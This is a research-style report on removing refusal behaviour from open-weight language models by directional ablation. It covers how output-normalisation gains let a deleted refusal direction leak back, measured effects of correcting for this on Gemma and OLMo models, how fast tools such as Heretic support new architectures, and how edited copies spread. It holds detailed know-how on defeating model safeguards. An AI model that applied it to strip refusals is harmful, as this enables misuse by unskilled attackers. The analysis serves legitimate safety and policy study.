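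No published study appears to have tested directional ablation on DeepSeek V4. The same algebra applies to it and GLM-5.3-Flash because both use mHC with four streams, and Zhao and colleagues' measurements don't suggest that the streams protect refusal. But the evidence for multi-stream designs comes from a single model, so it is weaker than the evidence for routed experts or recurrent layers. DeepSeek V4 also stores its routed experts as 4-bit numbers, so rounding could restore more of a deleted direction than it did in GLM-5.3-Flash.

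## Models that normalise each block's output

Hyper-connections cannot bring back a deleted direction because they multiply whole streams by single numbers. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 have one residual stream, but they multiply each feature of a block's output by its own number before adding the output to that stream. This scaling can bring back a deleted direction even if the editor has found every matrix that writes to the stream.

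### What the normalisation does

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Most current language models use root-mean-square normalisation, or RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as follows:

RMS(u) = √((u₁² + … + u_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(u) = γ ⊙ u / RMS(u)

Here d is the number of features, γ contains one learned gain for each feature, and ⊙ is again coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. For the vector (3, 1), the root mean square is √5, or about 2.24. With gains of 1 and 2, the result is (1.34, 0.89).

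The division gives every vector the same length, so the results all lie on a sphere. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out. Stretching by different amounts along different axes changes angles, so perpendicular vectors may not stay perpendicular.

A model can normalise at three places, which *Transforming Rank* (2026) combines in one formula. Slightly simplified, with N for a normalisation and F for an attention or feed-forward block, it is

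x_next = N_sum(x + N_out(F(N_in(x))))

Most current models use only N_in, which rescales the copy of the stream that the block reads. The original 2017 transformer used only N_sum, which the literature usually calls Post-LN. Young's "post-norm" refers to N_out, which comes between the output matrix and the stream. Gemma 2 uses both N_in and N_out, as the formulas in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) show. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, but the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives a formula with only N_out. Whether OLMo 2 also uses N_in doesn't matter for directional ablation, because only N_out acts on the output matrix's result.

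Developers normalise outputs to make training more stable, so any protection for refusal would be a side effect. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that with N_in alone, the variance of the activations could grow exponentially with depth, because nothing limits the size of a block's output. Adding N_out made the growth roughly linear and raised the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks from 53.7% to 56.6%. The OLMo 2 team moved the normalisation from the input to the output and added another inside the attention block. Together, these changes lowered a measure of sudden spikes in the training gradients from 0.108 to 0.069.

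### How the deleted direction returns

The usual estimate of the refusal direction r comes from the residual stream, after the normalisation, but weight orthogonalization changes the output matrix, before it. Suppose that the edited matrix produces an output u with no component along r, so that r·u = 0. After normalisation, the stream receives a vector y whose component along r is

r·y = (γ₁r₁u₁ + … + γ_d r_d u_d) / RMS(u)

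Dividing u by RMS(u) keeps its dot product with r at zero. Multiplying by the gains also keeps it at zero if they are all equal, because they factor out of the sum. If the gains differ, the terms of the sum no longer cancel.

If r = (1, 1)/√2 and a block originally outputs (3, 1), the edit subtracts (2, 2) and leaves u = (1, −1), so r·u = 0 as intended. The root mean square of u is 1, so the division changes nothing. Gains of 1 and 2 then turn u into (1, −2), whose component along r is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Without the edit, the stream would have received (1.34, 0.89), with a component of 1.58. The edit therefore reverses the component's sign and more than halves its size, but does not remove it. The remaining component depends only on the difference between the gains, so gains of 11 and 12 would also give −0.71.

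Dividing by RMS(u) also changes the result, because the edit shortens the block's output and the normalisation scales what is left back to the standard length. If both gains in the example were 1, the part of the output perpendicular to r would enter the stream as (0.45, −0.45) before the edit and as (1, −1) after it. The change is probably slight in a real model, where r accounts for only a small part of a typical output. But even with equal gains, editing the weights is not exactly equivalent to ablating the activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the two as mathematically identical in effect, which is true only of models that do not normalise outputs.

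Deleting r from the stream while the model runs still works if the deletion comes after the normalisation. The leak therefore interferes with the standard way of storing the edit in the weights, but it is not evidence that these models lack a refusal direction.

A leak does not necessarily restore refusal. If the leak were the same for every request, the later layers would receive a constant shift that carried no information about harm. A leak can carry the refusal signal only if the rest of the block's output differs between harmful and harmless requests. It probably does, if only because their topics differ, but how much this matters will vary between models.

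Ignoring output normalisation can also distort research that aims only to understand refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the output of OLMo's attention blocks into contributions from individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each block. These contributions should add up to the block's output, but they came to 3.05 times that amount when the calculation ignored the normalisation. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. For Llama 3.1, which does not normalise its block outputs, the ratio was 1.0008 with no correction. The study's main causal test was unaffected because it swapped activations directly instead of reconstructing them from the weights.

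### What happened when Young corrected for the gains

Young measured the effect of the leak as a control in his 2026 comparison of older and newer releases, which found that refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones. He applied one direction-based method to four models that normalise each block's output, first in its standard form and then with a correction for the gains. The method takes a single direction, subtracts the part it shares with the average harmless activation, and removes the rest from the edited matrices while approximately preserving the size of each row. Young then used an automatic judge to measure residual refusal, the share of harmful requests an edited model still refuses, on 972 prompts not used to choose the edits.

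The table's capability columns give the average change from the unedited model over five tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and programming. The refusal rates after the corrected edit and the capability averages for the standard edit are calculated from Young's figures.

| Model | Refusal, unedited | Refusal, standard edit | Refusal, corrected edit | Capability, standard edit | Capability, corrected edit |
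|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 45.2% | 41.0% | −0.4 points | no significant change |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 40.4% | 20.5% | −0.5 points | −21.4 points |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 0.5% | −1.4 points | −8.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 65.0% | 57.5% | +0.4 points | no significant change |

The correction lowered residual refusal by 4.2 percentage points on Gemma-2-27B, 19.9 on Gemma-4-31B, 3.1 on OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 on Olmo-3.1-32B. Gemma-4-31B's residual refusal was 40% after the standard edit, and about half of that disappeared when the same method took the gains into account. Someone who had tried only the standard edit might have attributed all of it to the model's safety training.

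On that model, though, the correction also lowered the average capability score by 21.4 points, mostly because of programming. The score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, dropped from 93% to about 40%, while arithmetic hardly changed. OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points, again mainly in programming. Young warns that the corrected edits to these two models were also stronger. Some of the extra reduction in refusal may therefore have come from changing the models more, rather than from stopping the leak. The results for Gemma-2-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B are easier to interpret because refusal fell without a significant loss on any test, but the gains from the correction were only 4.2 and 7.5 points.

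The safeguard against damaging edits did not catch these losses. Young accepted an edit only if the model's probabilities for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts diverged from the original's by at most 0.1. On Gemma-4-31B, the corrected edit scored 0.061, slightly better than the standard edit's 0.069. Over whole answers, however, the corrected edit's divergence per token was 0.128, compared with 0.007 for the standard edit.

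The 21-point loss comes from this particular correction, not from removing refusal from Gemma-4-31B in general. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation left 0.6% of requests refused on the same model and lowered capability by about 2 points on average. It tries to match a matrix's outputs on harmful prompts to its outputs on harmless ones, and outputs that match before normalisation also match afterwards, regardless of the gains. Uneven gains are therefore a poor defence against refusal removal, even where they make directional ablation less effective.

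### How much the leak explains

Each figure in the table comes from a single automated search for a good edit. When Young repeated the search on two smaller models, the results had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 points for the difference between two searches. Three of the four reductions are well below 13 points, and the largest, 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B, is less than twice that figure. All four reductions are statistically significant across prompts, but that test accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not in the search. Refusal fell on all four models, which is some evidence that the correction helps, although this would happen by chance one time in 16 if the correction had no effect.

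The Gemma-4-31B result calls for caution for another reason. On the 100 prompts that the search used to choose its edits, counting refusal phrases gave 80 refusals after the standard edit and 78 after the corrected one. The large difference appeared only on the other prompts, where the method of recognising refusals was also different.

If the leak explains the reductions, one might expect the correction to help most where the gains are most uneven. Young found that the gains vary much more in the Gemma models, where their standard deviation was typically 0.38 to 0.68 times their average, compared with 0.09 to 0.34 times in the OLMo models. At least one feature had a gain more than 20 times the median for its layer in 39 of the 92 output normalisations in Gemma-2-27B and 27 of the 120 in Gemma-4-31B, but in only 3 and 1 of the 128 in the two OLMo models.

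Young considers this consistent with the correction's larger effect on the Gemma models, but that difference comes entirely from Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-2-27B has outliers in a greater share of its normalisations, yet its refusal rate fell by less than Olmo-3.1-32B's. The overall spread of the gains may be the wrong measure, because a leak depends on the gains of the features that r uses and on what else the block writes to them. Young checked that the corrected weights satisfied the intended equation, but he did not measure how much of r still reached the stream in the running models. That measurement would show directly how large the leak was and whether the correction had stopped it.

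Plain difference-in-means ablation, without the refinements of the method Young corrected, left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90% of harmful requests, about as many as before. The same method lowered Gemma-2-27B's refusal rate from 88% to 74%. The two models' gains are similarly uneven, so uneven gains alone cannot explain the different results. Young did not test other possible causes, such as a few very large activations distorting the estimate of r.

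He also did not correct the plain method, so its results on these four models may still include a leak of unknown size.

For the method he corrected, the leak accounts for only a small part of the refusals that remained on two of the models. After the correction, Gemma-2-27B still refused 41% of harmful requests and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 57.5%. The control does not show whether the search left the edit incomplete in some layers, the estimate of r was poor, or refusal in these models depends on more than one direction.

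## How quickly tools catch up and what the delay is worth

A model can keep its refusals for a while only because nobody has written the software to edit it. One programmer can write that software for everyone, without discovering anything new about refusal.

### Why new designs break the tools

According to Heretic's documentation, the program changes two kinds of matrix, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection, and cannot process models that lack them. Such a program finds the matrices by their names and positions in the model's code, so it misses a Mamba layer's output matrix, which has a different name. Hybrids also cause problems if the program checks only one layer and is written as though the rest have the same parts.

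For speed, developers of many models store all of a layer's routed experts in one three-dimensional block of numbers instead of in separate matrices. A program written for separate matrices may crash on the block, or it may skip the experts and leave most of the refusals in place, as in the partial edits of GLM-5.3-Flash.

Compressed number formats are a third obstacle. In a typical 4-bit format, small groups of weights share a scale factor, so a program has to unpack the stored values before it can subtract anything from them. The unpacked weights take up much more memory. A model with 100 billion parameters occupies about 50 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and 200 gigabytes at sixteen.

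Companies that release new models have good reason to remove many of these obstacles themselves, because customers can't use a model that standard software can't load. A PyTorch article lists many hybrid models that already run in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Once standard software can load a model, much of the work of adapting an editing tool to it is done.

When a tool lists a model as supported, this also means only that the program runs to completion on that model, not that it has removed refusal. For example, Heretic's documentation lists models with output normalisation as compatible, although the standard edit is incomplete on them.

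### Heretic and the hybrid Qwen models

The best-documented case of a tool catching up is Heretic's support for hybrids. A copy of its documentation stored in April 2026 listed state-space models, hybrids and models with inhomogeneous layers as incompatible. In November, Young reported running Heretic 2.0 on two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, both of which alternate between linear attention and full attention.

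Heretic took 78 days to add official support for Qwen3.5. Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 model on 16 February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. Support came in Heretic 1.3, which AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* dates to 5 May. The release notes credit one contributor with adding support for Qwen3.5 and another with adding Gemma 4. By June, Heretic's introductory page listed "some hybrid models like Qwen3.5" as supported, but not pure state-space models.

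The 78 days probably overstate the gap. GitHub numbers contributions to Heretic in the order people submit them. The Qwen3.5 contribution is number 187 and the Gemma 4 contribution is number 287, so the Qwen3.5 code was available for some time before version 1.3 included it, to anyone willing to use an unfinished version. The documentation may also have been out of date by April.

Sources conflict on whether Heretic works with pure state-space models. Young's 2025 comparison found that it could process Falcon-Mamba-7B, but the April documentation and the June page both list such models as unsupported. The June page says they are unsupported "out of the box", so Heretic might work on them if users adapt it, though that may not explain the conflict. Either way, a compatibility list doesn't reliably show which models a determined user can edit.

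Other tools have been slower. Young notes that version 0.1.4 of OBLITERATUS, a rival toolkit, does not support Qwen3.5-4B, which came out nine months before his study. This delay offers little protection, because somebody needs only one working tool to edit a model and share the result, which other people can then run without any editing tool.

### From release to first modified copy

Gemma 4 shows how much the measured delay depends on which event one counts. Google released the model on 2 April 2026. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, said he had removed its safeguards within 90 minutes. Within 48 hours, another developer had published modified versions of all four sizes, including one with routed experts. Heretic added official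 support after 33 days.

An early copy may still refuse many harmful prompts. In *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, gustipardo tested the 48-hour versions of the three dense sizes on 100 harmful prompts in each of seven languages. A judge model counted only full answers as compliance. The edit raised average compliance from 4.1% to 42.9% for the smallest model, from 10.7% to 68.1% for the middle one and from 13.1% to 64.4% for the largest.

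By November, Young's run of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation had left the largest model refusing only 0.6% of harmful requests. The figures from the two tests are not directly comparable, because the tests used different prompts and judges and Young's used only English prompts. They do suggest that near-complete removal came later than the first edited upload. People may therefore have to wait weeks or months to download a thoroughly edited model, even when the first edited copy appears in two days.

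Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that a company launched a modified version of GLM-5.3 the month after the original came out, so the two releases were at most about two months apart.

These cases are highly selective, so they show how quickly refusal can be removed from a popular model but not how long removal usually takes. Fast modifications get reported, while failed attempts usually leave no upload or date. The 90-minute figure is also a developer's own claim, and he has a strong incentive to advertise his tool's speed. Gemma and Qwen are among the most popular families to modify, so many people are ready to adapt tools to them. A little-used model might remain unmodified for years just because nobody wants a modified copy, which may be why support for pure state-space models has lagged.

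### How one edited copy becomes many

Modified models are now easy to find. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News from May 2026, counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

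10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this growth. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and includes models modified by fine-tuning as well as by abliteration. People published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In November 2025, its first month in the data, Heretic already accounted for more than half of the new originals. Automation seems to have shortened the work for people who already modified models and brought in others who could not have done it by hand.

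None of these counts is precise. 10a Labs counted repositories rather than distinct models and used GPT-5 to classify them, without human checks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted far more, 11,598 uncensored models, even though its data ended a year earlier. But its list includes GPT-J-6B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which are base models that never received refusal training. All the counts still show rapid growth.

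Copying makes the supply of these models hard to reduce. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so action against a few accounts could in principle affect much of the supply. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that versions of its models persist elsewhere.

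The compressed copies matter because most people can't run a large model in its original form. 10a Labs also counted public applications built on uncensored models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before Heretic existed and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that makes models easy to run on a home computer. This suggests that the difficulty of using modified models limited demand more than a shortage of them did.

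An unfamiliar architecture can cause a second delay, until programs such as Ollama can run it. But this delay affects the original model as much as the edited one. It ends when ordinary users get the support they want, and a developer who prolonged it would drive away customers.

Size is a more lasting obstacle because the largest open-weight models need hardware that few individuals own. 10a Labs found that 41% of the entries in its data had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for laptops and consumer graphics cards. A hosted service removes this obstacle by running the modified model on its own machines.

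Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, lets customers use its edited version of GLM-5.3 through a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report from September 2026. The company promotes the model for offensive security work and testing other AI systems. One of its founders argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Critics expect people to use the model for harm.

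A hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, has an operator who can refuse requests or close accounts. Abliteration.ai told Gizmodo that its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can add their own restrictions, but the company had no robust identity checks at launch. Gizmodo reports that no US federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, and that a voluntary scheme for pre-release testing exempts open-source models. A hosted service gives regulators an operator to regulate, but it also makes large modified models available to people who could not run them themselves.

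### What a delay is worth

How much a delay matters depends first on how long a model remains useful to an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so newer releases soon overtake any given model. The table shows how much of an assumed one-year useful life each delay would cover.

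| Delay | Example | Share of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | Weidmann's edit of Gemma 4 | 0.02% |
| 2 days | First public copies of all Gemma 4 sizes | 0.5% |
| 30 days | Hypothetical | 8% |
| 33 days | Official Heretic support for Gemma 4 | 9% |
| 78 days | Official Heretic support for Qwen3.5 | 21% |

The share of a model's useful life that a delay covers is only a rough guide to the share of harm it prevents. A delay may prevent more harm than that share suggests if the model is good at finding software flaws, because such a model may be most dangerous in the first days after release, before anyone has used it to find and fix them. A delay prevents less if the model could help somebody make a weapon. That knowledge doesn't go out of date, so the model could still help after better models exist. Its useful life is therefore much longer than a year, and a 30-day delay covers much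 less of it.

The case for delay is strongest for attackers with little skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this distinction into a mathematical model of release decisions. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, but the safeguards still deter a share δ of opportunistic misuse. They also impose a cost, because they hinder some defensive work. If two versions of a model are otherwise equally beneficial and equally risky, the version with safeguards is better when

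δm > βfd

Here m is the harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, f is the share of defensive work that the safeguards obstruct, d is the defenders' capability, and β is the harm that each unit of that capability prevents.

Commey treats δ as fixed, but it should fall once an edited copy is available, because people who could not have edited the model can download it. Some people won't look for an edited copy, so refusal would still deter some misuse. If it deters 60% of opportunistic misuse before an edited copy appears and 20% afterwards, a 30-day delay raises the average share deterred over a year from 20% to 23.3%, and a two-day delay raises it to 20.2%. On these assumptions, most of refusal's value against unskilled users comes from the people it still deters after an edited copy appears, not from the delay.

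A delay can also give defenders time to prepare, but only if they use it. Commey's model includes a policy that gives selected defenders access to a model before its public release. The head start succeeds if they deploy their protection before the window closes and before attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere. The probability of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. The same formula can describe an open-weight model that remains unedited for a time τ, provided that defenders can do their work with the refusals still in place.

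With Commey's illustrative rates, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. A 30-day delay then succeeds 18% of the time and a two-day delay 1.4% of the time. If defenders needed only 15 days on average, the figures would be 84% and 12%. A month's delay is therefore valuable when defenders can act within weeks, such as by patching a known set of programs, but worth little when the defence takes many months, as replacing old hospital equipment does.

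The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. Commey compares the defenders' window to the practice of keeping a software flaw secret while the manufacturer repairs it, so that updated copies are safe when the flaw becomes public. But releasing a safer version of a model doesn't fix the copies people already have. Any benefit from the delay has to come from preparations elsewhere, and the edited model remains available indefinitely afterward. The protection also doesn't accumulate over successive releases. If every new architecture took 30 days to edit, attackers would stay 30 days behind.

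Delay can also hurt defenders. If an unusual architecture makes refusal hard to remove, security teams that want to remove it have to wait too. After attackers used AI agents against Hugging Face in July 2026, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that security staff can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. He has a business interest in open models, and he was defending them in general rather than edited ones. But the harm he describes is the one that f represents in Commey's inequality.

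Fine-tuning shortens any delay that depends on directional ablation alone. An attacker can train the model further on examples of compliance, which takes more computing than ablation but no knowledge of the refusal direction or of which matrices write it. Fine-tuning uses general training software, which developers have reason to support so that customers can adapt their models. Young left fine-tuning out of his study, so his figures for residual refusal don't show how much refusal would survive it. Fine-tuning also works on models with routed experts, as the SafeMoE experiments on GPT-OSS 20B showed.

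The delay that matters is the time until the first method works. In Commey's model, each method independently has a constant chance of success per unit of time, and these rates add up. If ablation and fine-tuning would each take 30 days on average, the first success would come after 15 days on average. A third method with the same average would reduce this to 10 days. An architecture that blocked ablation completely would remove only ablation's rate from the total.

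Some developers try to limit what a model can do instead of relying on it to refuse. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Removing K3.1 Pro's refusals would not restore the missing training. But the drop in score was modest, and the model still outperformed its predecessor on the test.
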